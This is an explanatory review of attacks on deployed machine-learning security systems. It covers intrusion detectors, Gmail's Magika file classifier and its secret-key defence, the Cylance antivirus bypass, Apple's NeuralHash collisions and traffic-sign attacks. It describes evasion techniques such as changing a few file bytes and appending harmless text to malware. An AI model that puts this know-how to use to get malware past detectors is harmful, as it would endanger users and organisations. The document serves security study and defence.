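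Biggio replied that searching automatically over realistic changes to a program can expose blind spots even in a complex product. He agreed that the usual measures of perturbation size aren't much use for malware. Apruzzese and colleagues think that he and Berlin had different attackers in mind. Berlin's attacker needs thousands of files to get through, and a trace shared by those files would ruin the business. An attacker targeting one particular company may need only one file to work once, so Berlin's argument is much weaker in that case.

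Berlin's claim was also an untested bet, and a vendor's costs differ from its customers'. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that evades a detector: the customer pays the ransom, while the contract usually protects the detector's maker from liability. A vendor could therefore be right that a defence isn't worth paying for, even if its customers would benefit from it.

There were few public records of attacks on machine-learning systems in 2022. The consultancy Gartner had predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use adversarial examples, model theft or tampering with training data. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

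Those counts don't support Gartner's forecast, but they don't measure how often evasion happens either. A keyword search misses reports that use other words, companies that discover an evasion have little reason to publicise it, and unnoticed evasions go unreported. The search is also four years old, so it doesn't cover what criminals have done since.

### Network intrusion

The case against gradient attacks is strongest for network intrusion detectors, which watch the traffic on an organisation's network and warn its administrators of suspicious activity. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), first posted in 2023 and since revised, argues that an outsider lacks almost everything such an attack requires. The attacker can't query the detector and learn from its output, because the alerts go to the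 administrators. The attacker also doesn't know which measurements the detector takes from the traffic.

Many of those measurements are hard to change. A flag is either 0 or 1, a packet can't have a negative length, and the attacker doesn't control the replies, which come from the target's computers. Other measurements depend on each other, so an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack, and published attacks often haven't been tested for this. If an intruder controlled enough of the network to query the detector, simple trial and error would probably be enough to evade it.

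elShehaby and Matrawy found three published approaches that come close to being practical, each with a drawback:

- An attacker can pad packets with 1 to 100 random bytes without knowing anything about the detector. This sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect, much as random dictionary words backfired on spammers.
- An attacker can guess at the detector's reactions from response times and processor load, but these also vary for unrelated reasons, and the long observation increases the risk of discovery.
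- An attacker can train a substitute model on captured traffic. The published version assumed access to half of the target's training data.

They also tested whether regular retraining helps. Attacks using the current model's gradients sharply reduced the accuracy of three kinds of detector. After one day's retraining, accuracy was above 90% against attacks based on the old gradients. This recovery is surprisingly large, because adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data. The test covered only three days of traffic from one 2018 dataset, and the attacker never tried to build a better substitute model. Retraining may well hinder attackers, but this is too little evidence to rely on it.

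In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of network intrusion detectors and recommend a small network with one hidden layer and about 30 inputs. At a large perturbation budget, fewer than 30% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with more than half on deeper, adversarially trained networks. They attribute part of this robustness to gradient masking, which doesn't stop attacks that make blind changes without using gradients. They argue that such attacks are the most practical against these detectors, but all three attacks they tested use gradients.

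The same paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of any attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. But their case studies covered phishing, malware and spam, not network intrusions, and they acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

### Will attackers keep to cheap tricks?

Attackers' past habits are weak evidence of what they would do if those habits stopped working. If detectors learn to read blurred logos, some phishers will give up and others, like the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' model, will switch to the next cheapest method that is still profitable. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future.

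Attackers could well turn to optimisation next. Berlin himself says it takes little computation, and free software already does it. elShehaby and Matrawy used a public library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, to generate their gradient attacks. Berlin's argument depends on the cost of the engineering, which he judged in 2022. Since then, AI agents have begun to write working attacks on some published defences. Those defences were for research models, so the results don't show that the cost has fallen enough to interest criminals, but they are a good reason to estimate it again.

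Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which attacks the file classifier in Gmail, considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. This usually takes more queries, but the fourth team in the phishing contest needed fewer than 10,000 for a perfect score. The attacker also needs to see the detector's output. An intruder on a company network usually can't, but a phisher can buy a subscription and wait for the blocklist to change.

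## What happened when Google attacked and repaired the file classifier in Gmail?

Magika, one of the models that check attachments in Gmail, identifies each attachment's file type. Google published the model and its parameters in February 2024, so anyone who wanted to attack it could download it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how Milad Nasr and nine colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind used those parameters to get a malicious file through Gmail, then helped to repair the version that Gmail runs. Seven of the ten had also helped to build Magika.

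### Why Gmail identifies files before scanning them

Gmail's most thorough malware scanners take too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so Gmail checks attachments in three stages. A quick scan first looks for the signatures of known malware. Several file-type detectors, including Magika, then identify the file's type and send it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs, which searches it in detail. If an attacker gets the detectors to mistake a malicious PDF for something else, the file avoids the PDF scanner and goes to one that isn't designed for PDFs and may miss the malware.

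The detectors have to look at a file's contents because anyone can change its name. Older tools do this with handwritten rules, which break easily. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, give the example of a widely used tool that recognised a line of JavaScript only after someone deleted the spaces around an equals sign. They instead trained a neural network on 24 million files of 113 types. On a test set of 1.2 million files, its average F1 score, which combines missed files and false identifications, was 99%. The best older tool scored 88%, counting only the types it supported. The team estimated that Magika sent Gmail's Microsoft Office scanners several million files a day that those scanners would otherwise have skipped. Magika therefore made Gmail better at catching ordinary malware, whatever its weaknesses under attack.

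Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Fratantonio and colleagues considered having it read more, but that would have slowed the model down, especially on files of 100 megabytes or more. With a fixed-size input, the model takes about the same time on a file of any size. It needed 5.77 milliseconds per file on a single processor when it handled files in batches, and Google runs it on hundreds of billions of files a week.

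The design that makes Magika fast also helps attackers. Magika reads only 0.03% of a five-megabyte file, and an attacker knows exactly which bytes it reads. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that someone could use the published model to find small changes that fool it, and that making the model resistant to them would take significant work. Gmail still adopted Magika alongside its older file-type detectors.

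### The attack on Magika

White-box access was a realistic assumption here, though it usually overstates what an attacker has. With permission from the Gmail team, Nasr and colleagues sent several files through Gmail and found that its classifier behaved like the public model. The two models had identical parameters. An attacker could therefore compute gradients and test changes on a private computer before sending anything to Gmail.

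Making a pixel slightly brighter barely changes an image, but changing a byte in a file from 65 to 66 can turn one instruction into another. The team therefore counted how many bytes changed, which is the l0 measure, and ignored how much each byte's value changed. They adapted an attack that Zou and colleagues had developed to get language models to answer harmful requests. It uses the gradient to find the bytes that most influence Magika's answer, tries replacements, and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, which measures how far Magika is from the mistake the attacker wants.

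The team tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. They first allowed any byte to change, even if the file would no longer open. Fewer than three changes fooled Magika on more than half of the files, and five were enough for about 90%. Five bytes are a millionth of a five-megabyte file but 0.3% of what Magika reads, a proportion in line with other adversarial attacks.

The team then allowed changes only where they would leave the file working. Most formats allow such changes, because programs ignore comments and many descriptive fields. Changing 13 bytes was enough for about 90% success, and with more changes the attack succeeded on every file. This second test covered only seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. The increase from five bytes to 13 therefore reflects a different set of files as well as the stricter rule. The team ran files to check that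 the malware still worked, but only those from their Gmail demonstration.

Changing only a few bytes can fool Magika, which shows how sensitive it is but not how hard the attack would be in practice. People notice too much noise in an image, but they don't usually read the bytes in an attachment. Nasr and colleagues point out that a malicious file with 1,000 changed bytes is still malicious if it runs.

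### One malicious PDF

To get malware through Gmail in their demonstration, Nasr and colleagues had to do more than fool Magika. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, so that the signature scan would not stop it. They altered it to fool the older file-type detectors as well as Magika. They also had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. Gmail then delivered the altered file to a second account that the team controlled.

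Without the file extension, the recipient's computer may be unable to open the file. Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, recognized the file type from the contents and opened the file in a PDF viewer. On other systems, an attacker might have to persuade the recipient to put the extension back, which might make a cautious person suspicious.

The demonstration shows that the attack was possible under these conditions, but not how often it would work. The 90% figure is for Magika alone, and the team gives no success rate for Gmail as a whole. It's also hard to tell how much fooling Magika contributed, because antivirus programs had already missed this PDF and Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too. Nasr and colleagues say the right scanner would have caught it, but they don't report sending the same PDF with its filename extension removed and its bytes unchanged. If Gmail had blocked that version,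 there would be much stronger evidence that fooling Magika got the PDF through.

Even so, they had found a real product in which computing gradients could be worth an attacker's effort.

### Defences that more computation could defeat

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's checks; they did not try to make it immune to adversarial examples. The first step was to give Gmail a private model with different parameters, which left attackers with transfer attacks and queries. In the team's tests, the attacker knew Magika's design and training method and had similar training data, but did not have the private parameters.

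Retraining the same network from a different random start helped at first. With ten changed bytes, attacks made on one substitute fooled the private model only 35% of the time. But the attacker could train several substitutes and look for changes that fooled all of them. Such changes probably exploit something the models all learned from the data, which the private model will have learned too, rather than an accident of one model's training. As the number of substitutes grew, the attack became nearly as effective as a white-box attack.

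Giving the private model a different architecture reduced transfer further, but an attacker could regain some of that transfer by using substitutes with a variety of architectures. The team also tried training the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This worked against an attacker with one substitute, but much less well against one who trained several in the same way.

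Another option was to keep secret which bytes the private model read, by moving each of the three slices by up to a few hundred bytes. But the number of possible positions is limited, and an attack using up to 4,096 substitute models that read different parts of the file succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could save computation by first sending test files and inferring the likely positions from the results.

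### What adversarial training would have cost

Adversarial training made the private model more robust to attacks that changed no more bytes than the attacks used in training. Beyond that number, attacks soon succeeded almost every time. The training also made the model worse at identifying ordinary files. The last column below converts the accuracy figures into errors.

| Bytes changed in training | Clean accuracy | Errors per million ordinary files |
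|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 97% | 30,000 |
| 15 | below 90% | more than 100,000 |

A drop of two percentage points in accuracy means 20,000 more misidentified files in every million. If Magika alone decided where files went, all of those could go to the wrong scanner. At 100 billion files a week, there would be two billion extra errors a week. The true number could be higher or lower, because the test set has equal numbers of every file type and real email does not. Most of the misidentified files would be harmless, but some malware would miss the right scanner even though its author had done nothing to disguise it. Gmail would have accepted these errors every day in return for protection against an attack that might be rare.

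Adversarial training might have given more robustness for the same loss of accuracy if Nasr and colleagues had used the standard method. That method, from Madry and colleagues, attacks the model that is being trained. Nasr and colleagues instead made their attacked files with the fixed public model, so the private model learned to resist changes that fooled a different network. They did not pursue adversarial training further, partly because an attacker could train substitute models in the same way.

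### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes before they reach the model. It uses a single round of AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes with a secret key. Each round replaces byte values using a table, rearranges and mixes the bytes, and combines them with material from the key. Full AES has at least ten rounds. Nasr and colleagues divided Magika's 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks, scrambled each with the same key, and trained the private model on the result.

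The model can still learn file types because identical blocks always come out identical after scrambling. Many PDFs begin with nearly the same characters, for example, so the model can learn the scrambled form of that opening. But blocks that are merely similar no longer look similar after two standard AES rounds. Changing a single input byte changes four of the 16 output bytes after one round and all 16 after two. This probably explains why accuracy fell significantly as the team added rounds. Accuracy also fell when they made the scrambling of each block depend on the blocks before it.

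An attacker without the key can train substitute models with other keys, but a change chosen to mislead a substitute has a different effect once the real key scrambles it. There are also far too many keys to try them all, whereas the slice positions had a limited range.

To test this, the team gave the attacker 512 substitutes, each with its own key, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Changing 50 bytes this way fooled the private model only about 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not have depended on the substitutes, since changing many bytes at random also causes errors. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, which is negligible compared with the several milliseconds that Magika takes.

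The attacker in this test knew how the defence worked and trained substitutes to match it, a kind of attack that many developers of failed defences had not allowed for. The comparison with the secret slice positions is less even, because the attack on that defence used up to 4,096 substitutes and the attack on this one used 512. More substitutes might have raised the 20%. All of these results come from people involved in the product, and outsiders can't test Gmail's private model directly.

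### Is it sound to rely on a secret?

The scrambled model still has adversarial examples, and the key only makes them harder to find. This resembles the defences that hid their gradients and later failed, but their developers had claimed robustness against attackers who knew everything about the model. Nasr and colleagues claim only that having the public model no longer helps someone attack the private one. They accept that an attacker with the private parameters and the key could still succeed.

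Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century security rule, holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and they are harder to replace than keys. Gmail's defence follows this rule in form, since the method is public.

The comparison with encryption is weaker in other ways. Confidence in AES comes from decades of attempts to break the full cipher, but a single round is easy to break for someone who can see both the input and the output. Gmail's attackers can't see the scrambled bytes, but they can see whether a message arrives, and nobody has proved how many attempts they would need to exploit that. Changing the key is also harder than changing a password, because the model was trained on files scrambled with one particular key and would need retraining. The original Magika took almost seven days to train on one graphics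 card, so Google could easily retrain the model if it found out that the key had leaked.

An attacker may not need the key, because they could send many versions of a file and see which get through. The team found that searching directly against the private model worked better than transferring attacks from another model. Gmail could make this search harder by blocking accounts that send hundreds of nearly identical attachments.

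Large edits are a more serious problem. The 20% figure is for 50 changed bytes, but malware authors have no reason to limit themselves to 50, and most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 changes in the first 2,048 bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that even random changes could fool the private model if there were enough of them.

The secret key is still a sensible layer of protection. It adds almost no overhead, and it stops attackers from preparing a file on the public model and expecting it to fool Gmail's. It would be a poor choice as the only protection, because a file that fools Magika by brute force can still reach the wrong scanner.

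### Changes to Magika since the study

Google released a new public version a month after the study. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports faster software and support for more than 200 file types, but doesn't mention adversarial attacks. The model's input has also changed. The code for Google's *magika 1.1.0* takes bytes only from the beginning and end of a file. The current public model reads 1,024 bytes from each end, according to the documentation for *Magika*, an adaptation of the software for the Elixir programming language. An attack prepared for the old model may therefore fail on the new one, but the new parameters are also public, so anyone can prepare a new attack.

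Google still uses Magika to route files in Gmail, according to its project page, which doesn't mention the secret key. Because the production model is private, outsiders can't check whether the defence has changed. The public version had more than a million downloads a month by late 2025, and any service that relies on it to route suspicious files has the weakness that Gmail had before the repair. Nasr and colleagues said they would release the code for their defence. Such a service could then train a private version with its own key, but it would have to collect its own training files.

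## Do laboratory attacks work on other commercial products?

Outsiders have attacked other commercial products, usually without the maker's help. They have fooled the traffic-sign readers in cars, the Cylance antivirus program, and NeuralHash, which Apple designed to recognise known illegal photographs. The attacks differed in what the attacker knew, how large the changes to the input were, and whether the attacker needed a gradient.

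### Traffic signs

Some cars have a camera that reads road signs, such as stop signs and speed limits. An attacker can try to hide a real sign from the camera, for example with stickers, or to make the system recognise a sign that isn't there. Either way, the attacker has to put a physical object by the road, and it has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The team printed altered speed-limit signs, with changes designed to be less noticeable to drivers. They treated the car's system as a black box. While computing each pattern, they randomly varied the image so that the pattern would not depend on one exact view. They report that the signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions.

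Most other researchers had tested their attacks only on academic models. In the first large-scale test on commercial systems, published attacks succeeded much less often overall than the academic results had suggested. Some worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems but did not match that success on the others.

One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory for that stretch of road once they have recognised it, even if the camera then loses sight of it. Academic tests that measure the share of video frames the model gets wrong don't account for this memory.

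Suppose a camera records 100 frames as a car approaches a stop sign, and stickers have a 99% chance of hiding the sign from the system in each frame. If the frames were independent and the system remembered the sign after one correct frame, the stickers would hide the sign for the whole approach only 37% of the time (0.99^100). With a 90% chance per frame, they would do so about once in 38,000 approaches.

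Memory makes fake signs more likely to fool the system, the opposite of its effect on attacks that hide signs. If frames were independent, a pattern that looks like a sign to the model in only 5% of frames would fool the system at least once in 99.4% of approaches. The real percentages would differ because neighbouring frames look alike and a system may wait for several matching frames before it accepts a sign. Even so, the frame-by-frame score can greatly overstate the danger from hidden signs and understate the danger from fake ones.

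Researchers are still actively studying fake signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies patterns that recognition models mistake for real signs but look harmless to people. All of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers. Someone who wanted cars to miss a stop sign could also cover or remove it, which would work on human drivers too.

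### The Cylance malware detector

The antivirus program CylancePROTECT uses a neural network to decide whether a Windows program is malicious. In July 2019 two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get most malware past it. They told SearchSecurity that the analysis, attack and write-up took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

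Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers took apart Cylance's malware detector without the company's help. They could do this because the product runs on customers' computers and includes the model. The researchers found the encrypted model and its key, but they didn't need to decrypt it at first because they could write a small program that called Cylance's own scoring function. That function gave a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, a score of −852 on a scale from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless).

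The detector turns each file into 7,000 numbers, and a neural network combines these into 256 numbers, then another 256, and finally a score. Many of the 7,000 depend on which pieces of text the file contains. A separate list of a few dozen exceptions can overrule the network, and one of them was named after an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance's developers had once had trouble with this game and retrained the network to accept it, which might have made the network favour any file containing the game's text.

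The researchers bought the game, which they later identified as Rocket League, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program, and added the text to the end of the Mimikatz file. This raised the file's score from −852 to 999. They then compared the game's text with the entries in the model, which let them cut the addition to 60 kilobytes.

Skylight also tried the method on malware that other people had chosen, and it worked on all ten programs in a list of the most common malware for May 2019. SecurityWeek reported that it worked on over 83% of a larger sample of 384 malicious files. When Skylight added the text several times to each file, 340 of the 384 (88.54%) passed as harmless.

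This was a large perturbation. Even the shortened text is more than 4,000 times as long as the 13 bytes that were enough to fool Gmail's file classifier about 90% of the time. But, as with Gmail attachments, the length hardly matters as long as the program still runs. The researchers had the whole network and could have computed a gradient, but they didn't. Their method was much like padding spam with harmless words, which Lowd and Meek had tested.

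### What the maker did

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed that this was a "universal bypass". It said the method defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances, and that customers also had other protections. Skylight had run some of the modified files on machines with Cylance installed, and nothing stopped them. This is evidence against the company's reply, though it covers only those files and Skylight's own settings. However, "universal" was too strong, since 44 of the 384 files failed to get through.

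Cylance estimated from its own tests that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, noted that even at that rate an attacker would need little effort or skill.

Skylight had published without warning the company first. BlackBerry Cylance released a patch three days later, with three changes:

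- The software that reads each file now looks for signs of tampering and stops them from affecting the score.
- The network now detects when certain features have too much influence on the result.
- The developers removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The company then asked the testing company SE Labs to attack the repaired version with Skylight's method and some others. BlackBerry Cylance's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reports that the detector caught every modified file, but doesn't give the number of files. This is good evidence that the original trick no longer worked on the version tested, but weaker evidence that new tricks would fail. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific text Skylight used, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to manipulate the score. It advised customers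 to use other kinds of protection as well.

On 7 September 2019 Skylight published the list of text used in the attack, which gave criminals a chance to copy it. Skylight said at the time that the method still worked on Cylance's home edition, but it could not check Cylance's claim to have fixed the business edition. Skylight had demonstrated the method on real malware, but neither it nor the CERT Coordination Center reports that a criminal used it.

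### A malicious program still has to run

Skylight could add text easily because Windows ignores extra bytes at the end of a program. Changing bytes elsewhere is riskier, since one wrong byte can stop the program from running. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) explains which changes are safe and how to search through them automatically. All three authors also worked at Pluribus One, a company Biggio and Roli co-founded.

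A Windows program begins with a header left over from the older DOS system. Windows uses only two parts of it, the letters "MZ" at the start and a four-byte number that gives the position of the main header, so an attacker can overwrite the rest. They can also insert new bytes before the main header and change that number to match, add a new section, or fill the gaps between existing sections.

The usual attack on images adds a perturbation δ directly to the input x. Demetrio and colleagues replace this addition with a function h that can make only safe changes:

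max over δ of L(h(x; δ), y; θ), with g(δ) ≤ ε

δ specifies the changes, such as which bytes to insert and where. L is the loss, written J earlier, and y, θ and ε have the same meanings as before. g measures the size of the change by counting the bytes the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. If h adds δ to x and g is one of the usual measures of size, the formula describes an ordinary attack on an image.

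The attacker can solve this problem with or without gradients. Demetrio and colleagues used gradients against networks that read a program's raw bytes. With at most 4 kilobytes of new content, 5 to 20 rounds of the attack lowered the networks' detection rates. Against a detector made of decision trees, which has no useful gradient, they used a genetic search. It copied parts of harmless programs into new sections of the malware, kept the combinations that lowered the detector's score, and varied those further. The search needed only 10 to 500 queries, but it added an average of 700 kilobytes, more than ten times the size of one copy of Skylight's text.

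The researchers then tested whether the attack would transfer to commercial products. They altered a sample of the well-known ransomware Petya until it fooled the decision-tree detector, then uploaded it to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. The number of programs that detected it fell from 59 to 40.

This is one sample, and the optimisation may not have caused all 19 misses. Some antivirus programs look for exact copies of known malware, and almost any change can defeat them. Skylight claims that more than half of competing products missed a copy of Mimikatz with a single changed byte. Demetrio and colleagues don't report what happened when they added the same amount of random content to Petya, which would have separated the effect of the optimisation from the effect of changing the file at all. They cite earlier work in which the same attack evaded commercial products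 with many other malware samples.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. The system used a network called NeuralHash to reduce each photo to a short code, called a hash, that should stay the same even if someone resizes or crops the photo. The phone would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images.

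NeuralHash first resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels. A network with 1.8 million parameters turns the pixels into 128 numbers, which define a point in a 128-dimensional space. A table of fixed numbers defines 96 planes through this space, and each bit of the hash records which side of one plane the point is on. A small change to the picture can change a bit if it pushes the point across a plane.

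An attacker with abuse images may want to alter them so that their hashes no longer match the list. An attacker who wants to frame an innocent person, or to flood Apple with false alarms, needs harmless pictures whose hashes match it. Two different pictures with the same hash are called a collision.

NeuralHash was easy to obtain because it was already on people's devices. Schneier noted in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that it had been in the iPhone's software since at least version 14.3. On 18 August a programmer using the name AsuharietYgvar published a reconstruction of the network, and someone else announced a collision within hours. According to press reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), Apple replied that the reconstructed version was not the final one.

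In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and measured how reliably such attacks worked. Since they couldn't use the real list, they made a substitute from 20,580 photographs of dogs. They then used gradients to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each one's hash moved towards that of a dog photo, with a penalty for visible damage. They also tested three attacks meant only to change a picture's hash. The table converts the size of the changes to the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image.

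| Attack | Success rate | Largest change to any value, on average | Optimisation steps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the hash of a dog photo | 90.81% | 40 steps | 1,190 |
| Change the hash, all pixels allowed | 100% | 0.6 steps | 5 |
| Change the hash, edges only | 99.95% | 11 steps | 150 |
| Change the hash, as few pixels as possible | 98.21% | 106 steps | 3,095 |

Changing a picture's hash is much easier than making it match a chosen one. The second attack in the table needed to flip only one of the hash's 96 bits, and its changes to the picture were so faint that saving it in an ordinary format might have rounded some of them away. But Struppek and colleagues also flipped more than half of the hash bits for every picture they tried, and the altered pictures still looked very similar to the originals.

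The collisions needed larger changes. The largest change to any pixel value in a picture was, on average, five times the usual laboratory budget of 8/255, though most values changed by much less. Many of the pictures had patches of false colour, some of them obvious. Struppek and colleagues also made the task easier by targeting the dog photo whose hash was already closest to each picture's. If hashes were random, a typical dog photo's hash would differ from a given picture's in 48 bits, while the closest of 20,580 would differ in about 29. An attacker with only a few hashes to target would probably find it harder to produce a collision.

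### Would Apple's other checks have stopped the attacks?

Apple's main reply was that a matching hash alone would not get anyone reported. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes three safeguards. Apple's servers could examine an account's matches only after there were about 30. A second, secret hash would then check small copies of those photos to reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash. Finally, a human reviewer would look at the copies before Apple reported the user.

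The threshold of 30 protects well against accidental matches. Apple had found three false matches among 100 million photos, but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average, and the chance of it containing 30 would be far below Apple's target of one in a trillion. The calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because someone who can make one collision can make more. At the success rate that Struppek and colleagues measured, an attacker would need about 33 pictures to get 30 collisions.

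The second hash is a more serious obstacle. The attacker would have to make each picture match an abuse image under a network that they could neither download nor query. 9to5Mac reported that the developer Brad Dwyer had easily told the first colliding pair apart using CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, which suggests that a different network could help. But nobody had designed that pair to fool CLIP, so the test is weak evidence about an attacker who prepares for a second network. Even if the attacker fooled both hashes, the reviewer would usually see a harmless picture, although a person could misjudge a small copy.

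Struppek and colleagues also suggested a second hash on the server, but warned that the company would need access to users' photos, which would weaken the promised privacy. Apple's design reduced this problem by letting its servers open only the small copies of matching photos, and only above the threshold. Struppek and colleagues attacked only NeuralHash, so their 90.81% figure is not the chance of getting an innocent person reported.

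Apple's further checks would not have helped against evasion, because they applied only to photos that had already matched. Keeping the final version secret would also have been difficult, because Apple planned to put it on every phone and said that outside researchers could inspect the code there. Struppek and colleagues thought that adversarial training might make the network harder to fool, but they didn't test this.

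These attacks were also demonstrations, since Apple had not begun to use the matching system when the first collisions appeared and nobody could have used one to get an innocent person reported. Once the system was running, people with illegal images would have had a strong reason to evade it, and they might not have needed gradients. In tests on more than a million pictures, rotating a picture by one degree changed over 5% of the bits in its hash on average, and flipping it from left to right changed 29%. Anyone with a simple image editor can flip a picture before uploading it and flip it back afterwards.

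## Why do benchmark gains often fail to protect deployed systems?

Benchmarks such as RobustBench restrict attackers to a fixed set of rules. The attacker takes a test image that someone else picked, changes each pixel value by no more than a set amount, and sends the result directly to a single model. These rules exclude flipping a photo to change its NeuralHash code or adding a game's text to a malicious program. Real attackers can make large changes, switch from one kind of change to another, pick their own inputs and keep trying. They also face a whole system rather than one model, which can make their work harder or easier.

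### Attackers need not keep changes small

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defences against small perturbations had no clear connection to security. Four of the five worked at Google, including Goodfellow, whose one-step attack had done much to start that research. The team counted well over fifty papers that used nearly the same rules as today's benchmarks. To find out which real attackers those rules described, they sorted attackers by the inputs each is free to submit.

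| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can notice | none found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that doesn't make people suspicious | a voicemail that secretly gives orders to a home voice assistant |
| Any input that carries the required content | spam, or malware that still works |
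| Anything at all | a fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

The first row most closely matches the benchmark rules, but they couldn't find a compelling real case for it. An attacker might prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover. But if the subtle change fails, an obvious one may still work. For example, people who watch an illegal boxing stream want the attacker to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border.

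The usual example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign that had been knocked over. Knocking over a sign requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

Apruzzese and colleagues object that this critique deals mostly with computer vision and with papers from before 2018. But their own phishing pages support it, since anyone can easily see the blurred logos and missing company names. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) also supports it. The team, from the University of Washington and Microsoft, had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users and tried to break them. They concluded that the adversarial examples researchers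 study most are not a significant concern for deployed systems.

A good defence of the benchmarks is that an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines a threat model as a function that gives, for each input, the set of inputs the attacker may submit in its place, including the original. A model's risk is its average worst-case loss over those sets, which adversarial training tries to minimise. Suppose a developer trains against a set S of small changes, while the real attacker has a larger set T that contains everything in S. The highest loss in T can't be lower than the highest loss in S, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against the real attacker. Resistance to small changes is therefore necessary for robustness, but not sufficient.

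The reply is correct whenever T contains S, but T often doesn't. Someone who puts a sign beside a road can't raise one pixel in a car's camera image by 3% and lower the next. Evtimov and colleagues say that most attackers who matter can't make such changes to a model's input. Against those attackers, a model could fail the benchmark and still be safe. Even where resistance to small changes is necessary, it protects nobody until the developer has also dealt with the large changes.

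### Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to others

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors treated small perturbations as a toy problem in 2014 and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI and several universities tested whether such solutions do carry over.

Training a network to resist one kind of change to an image can make it less robust to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested adversarially trained networks against 32 attacks of five types in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. One type, the elastic attack, warps the image by smoothly shifting its pixels. Training against strong warping generally made networks better at resisting strong warping but worse against every other type.

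The team's larger study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), covered 48 adversarially trained models and eight attacks, using 100 ImageNet classes. Four of the attacks were new. One adds fog, one adds snow, one covers the picture with a striped texture, and one alters the compressed image data stored in a JPEG file. The attacker optimises the details of each, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes. Light optimised snow did more harm than heavy random snow.

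The attacks differ in strength, so the team put the results on a common scale. For each attack, they added up a model's accuracy at six strengths, divided by the total for networks trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. If a model averages 30% accuracy in adversarial fog and the fog-trained networks average 60%, the model scores 50. The last column below is the mean score on six attacks that the developer is assumed not to have foreseen. The l-infinity budgets are in steps of 1/255. An l2 budget of 2,400, spread evenly, is about six such steps per pixel value.

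| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against l-infinity attacks | Mean score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
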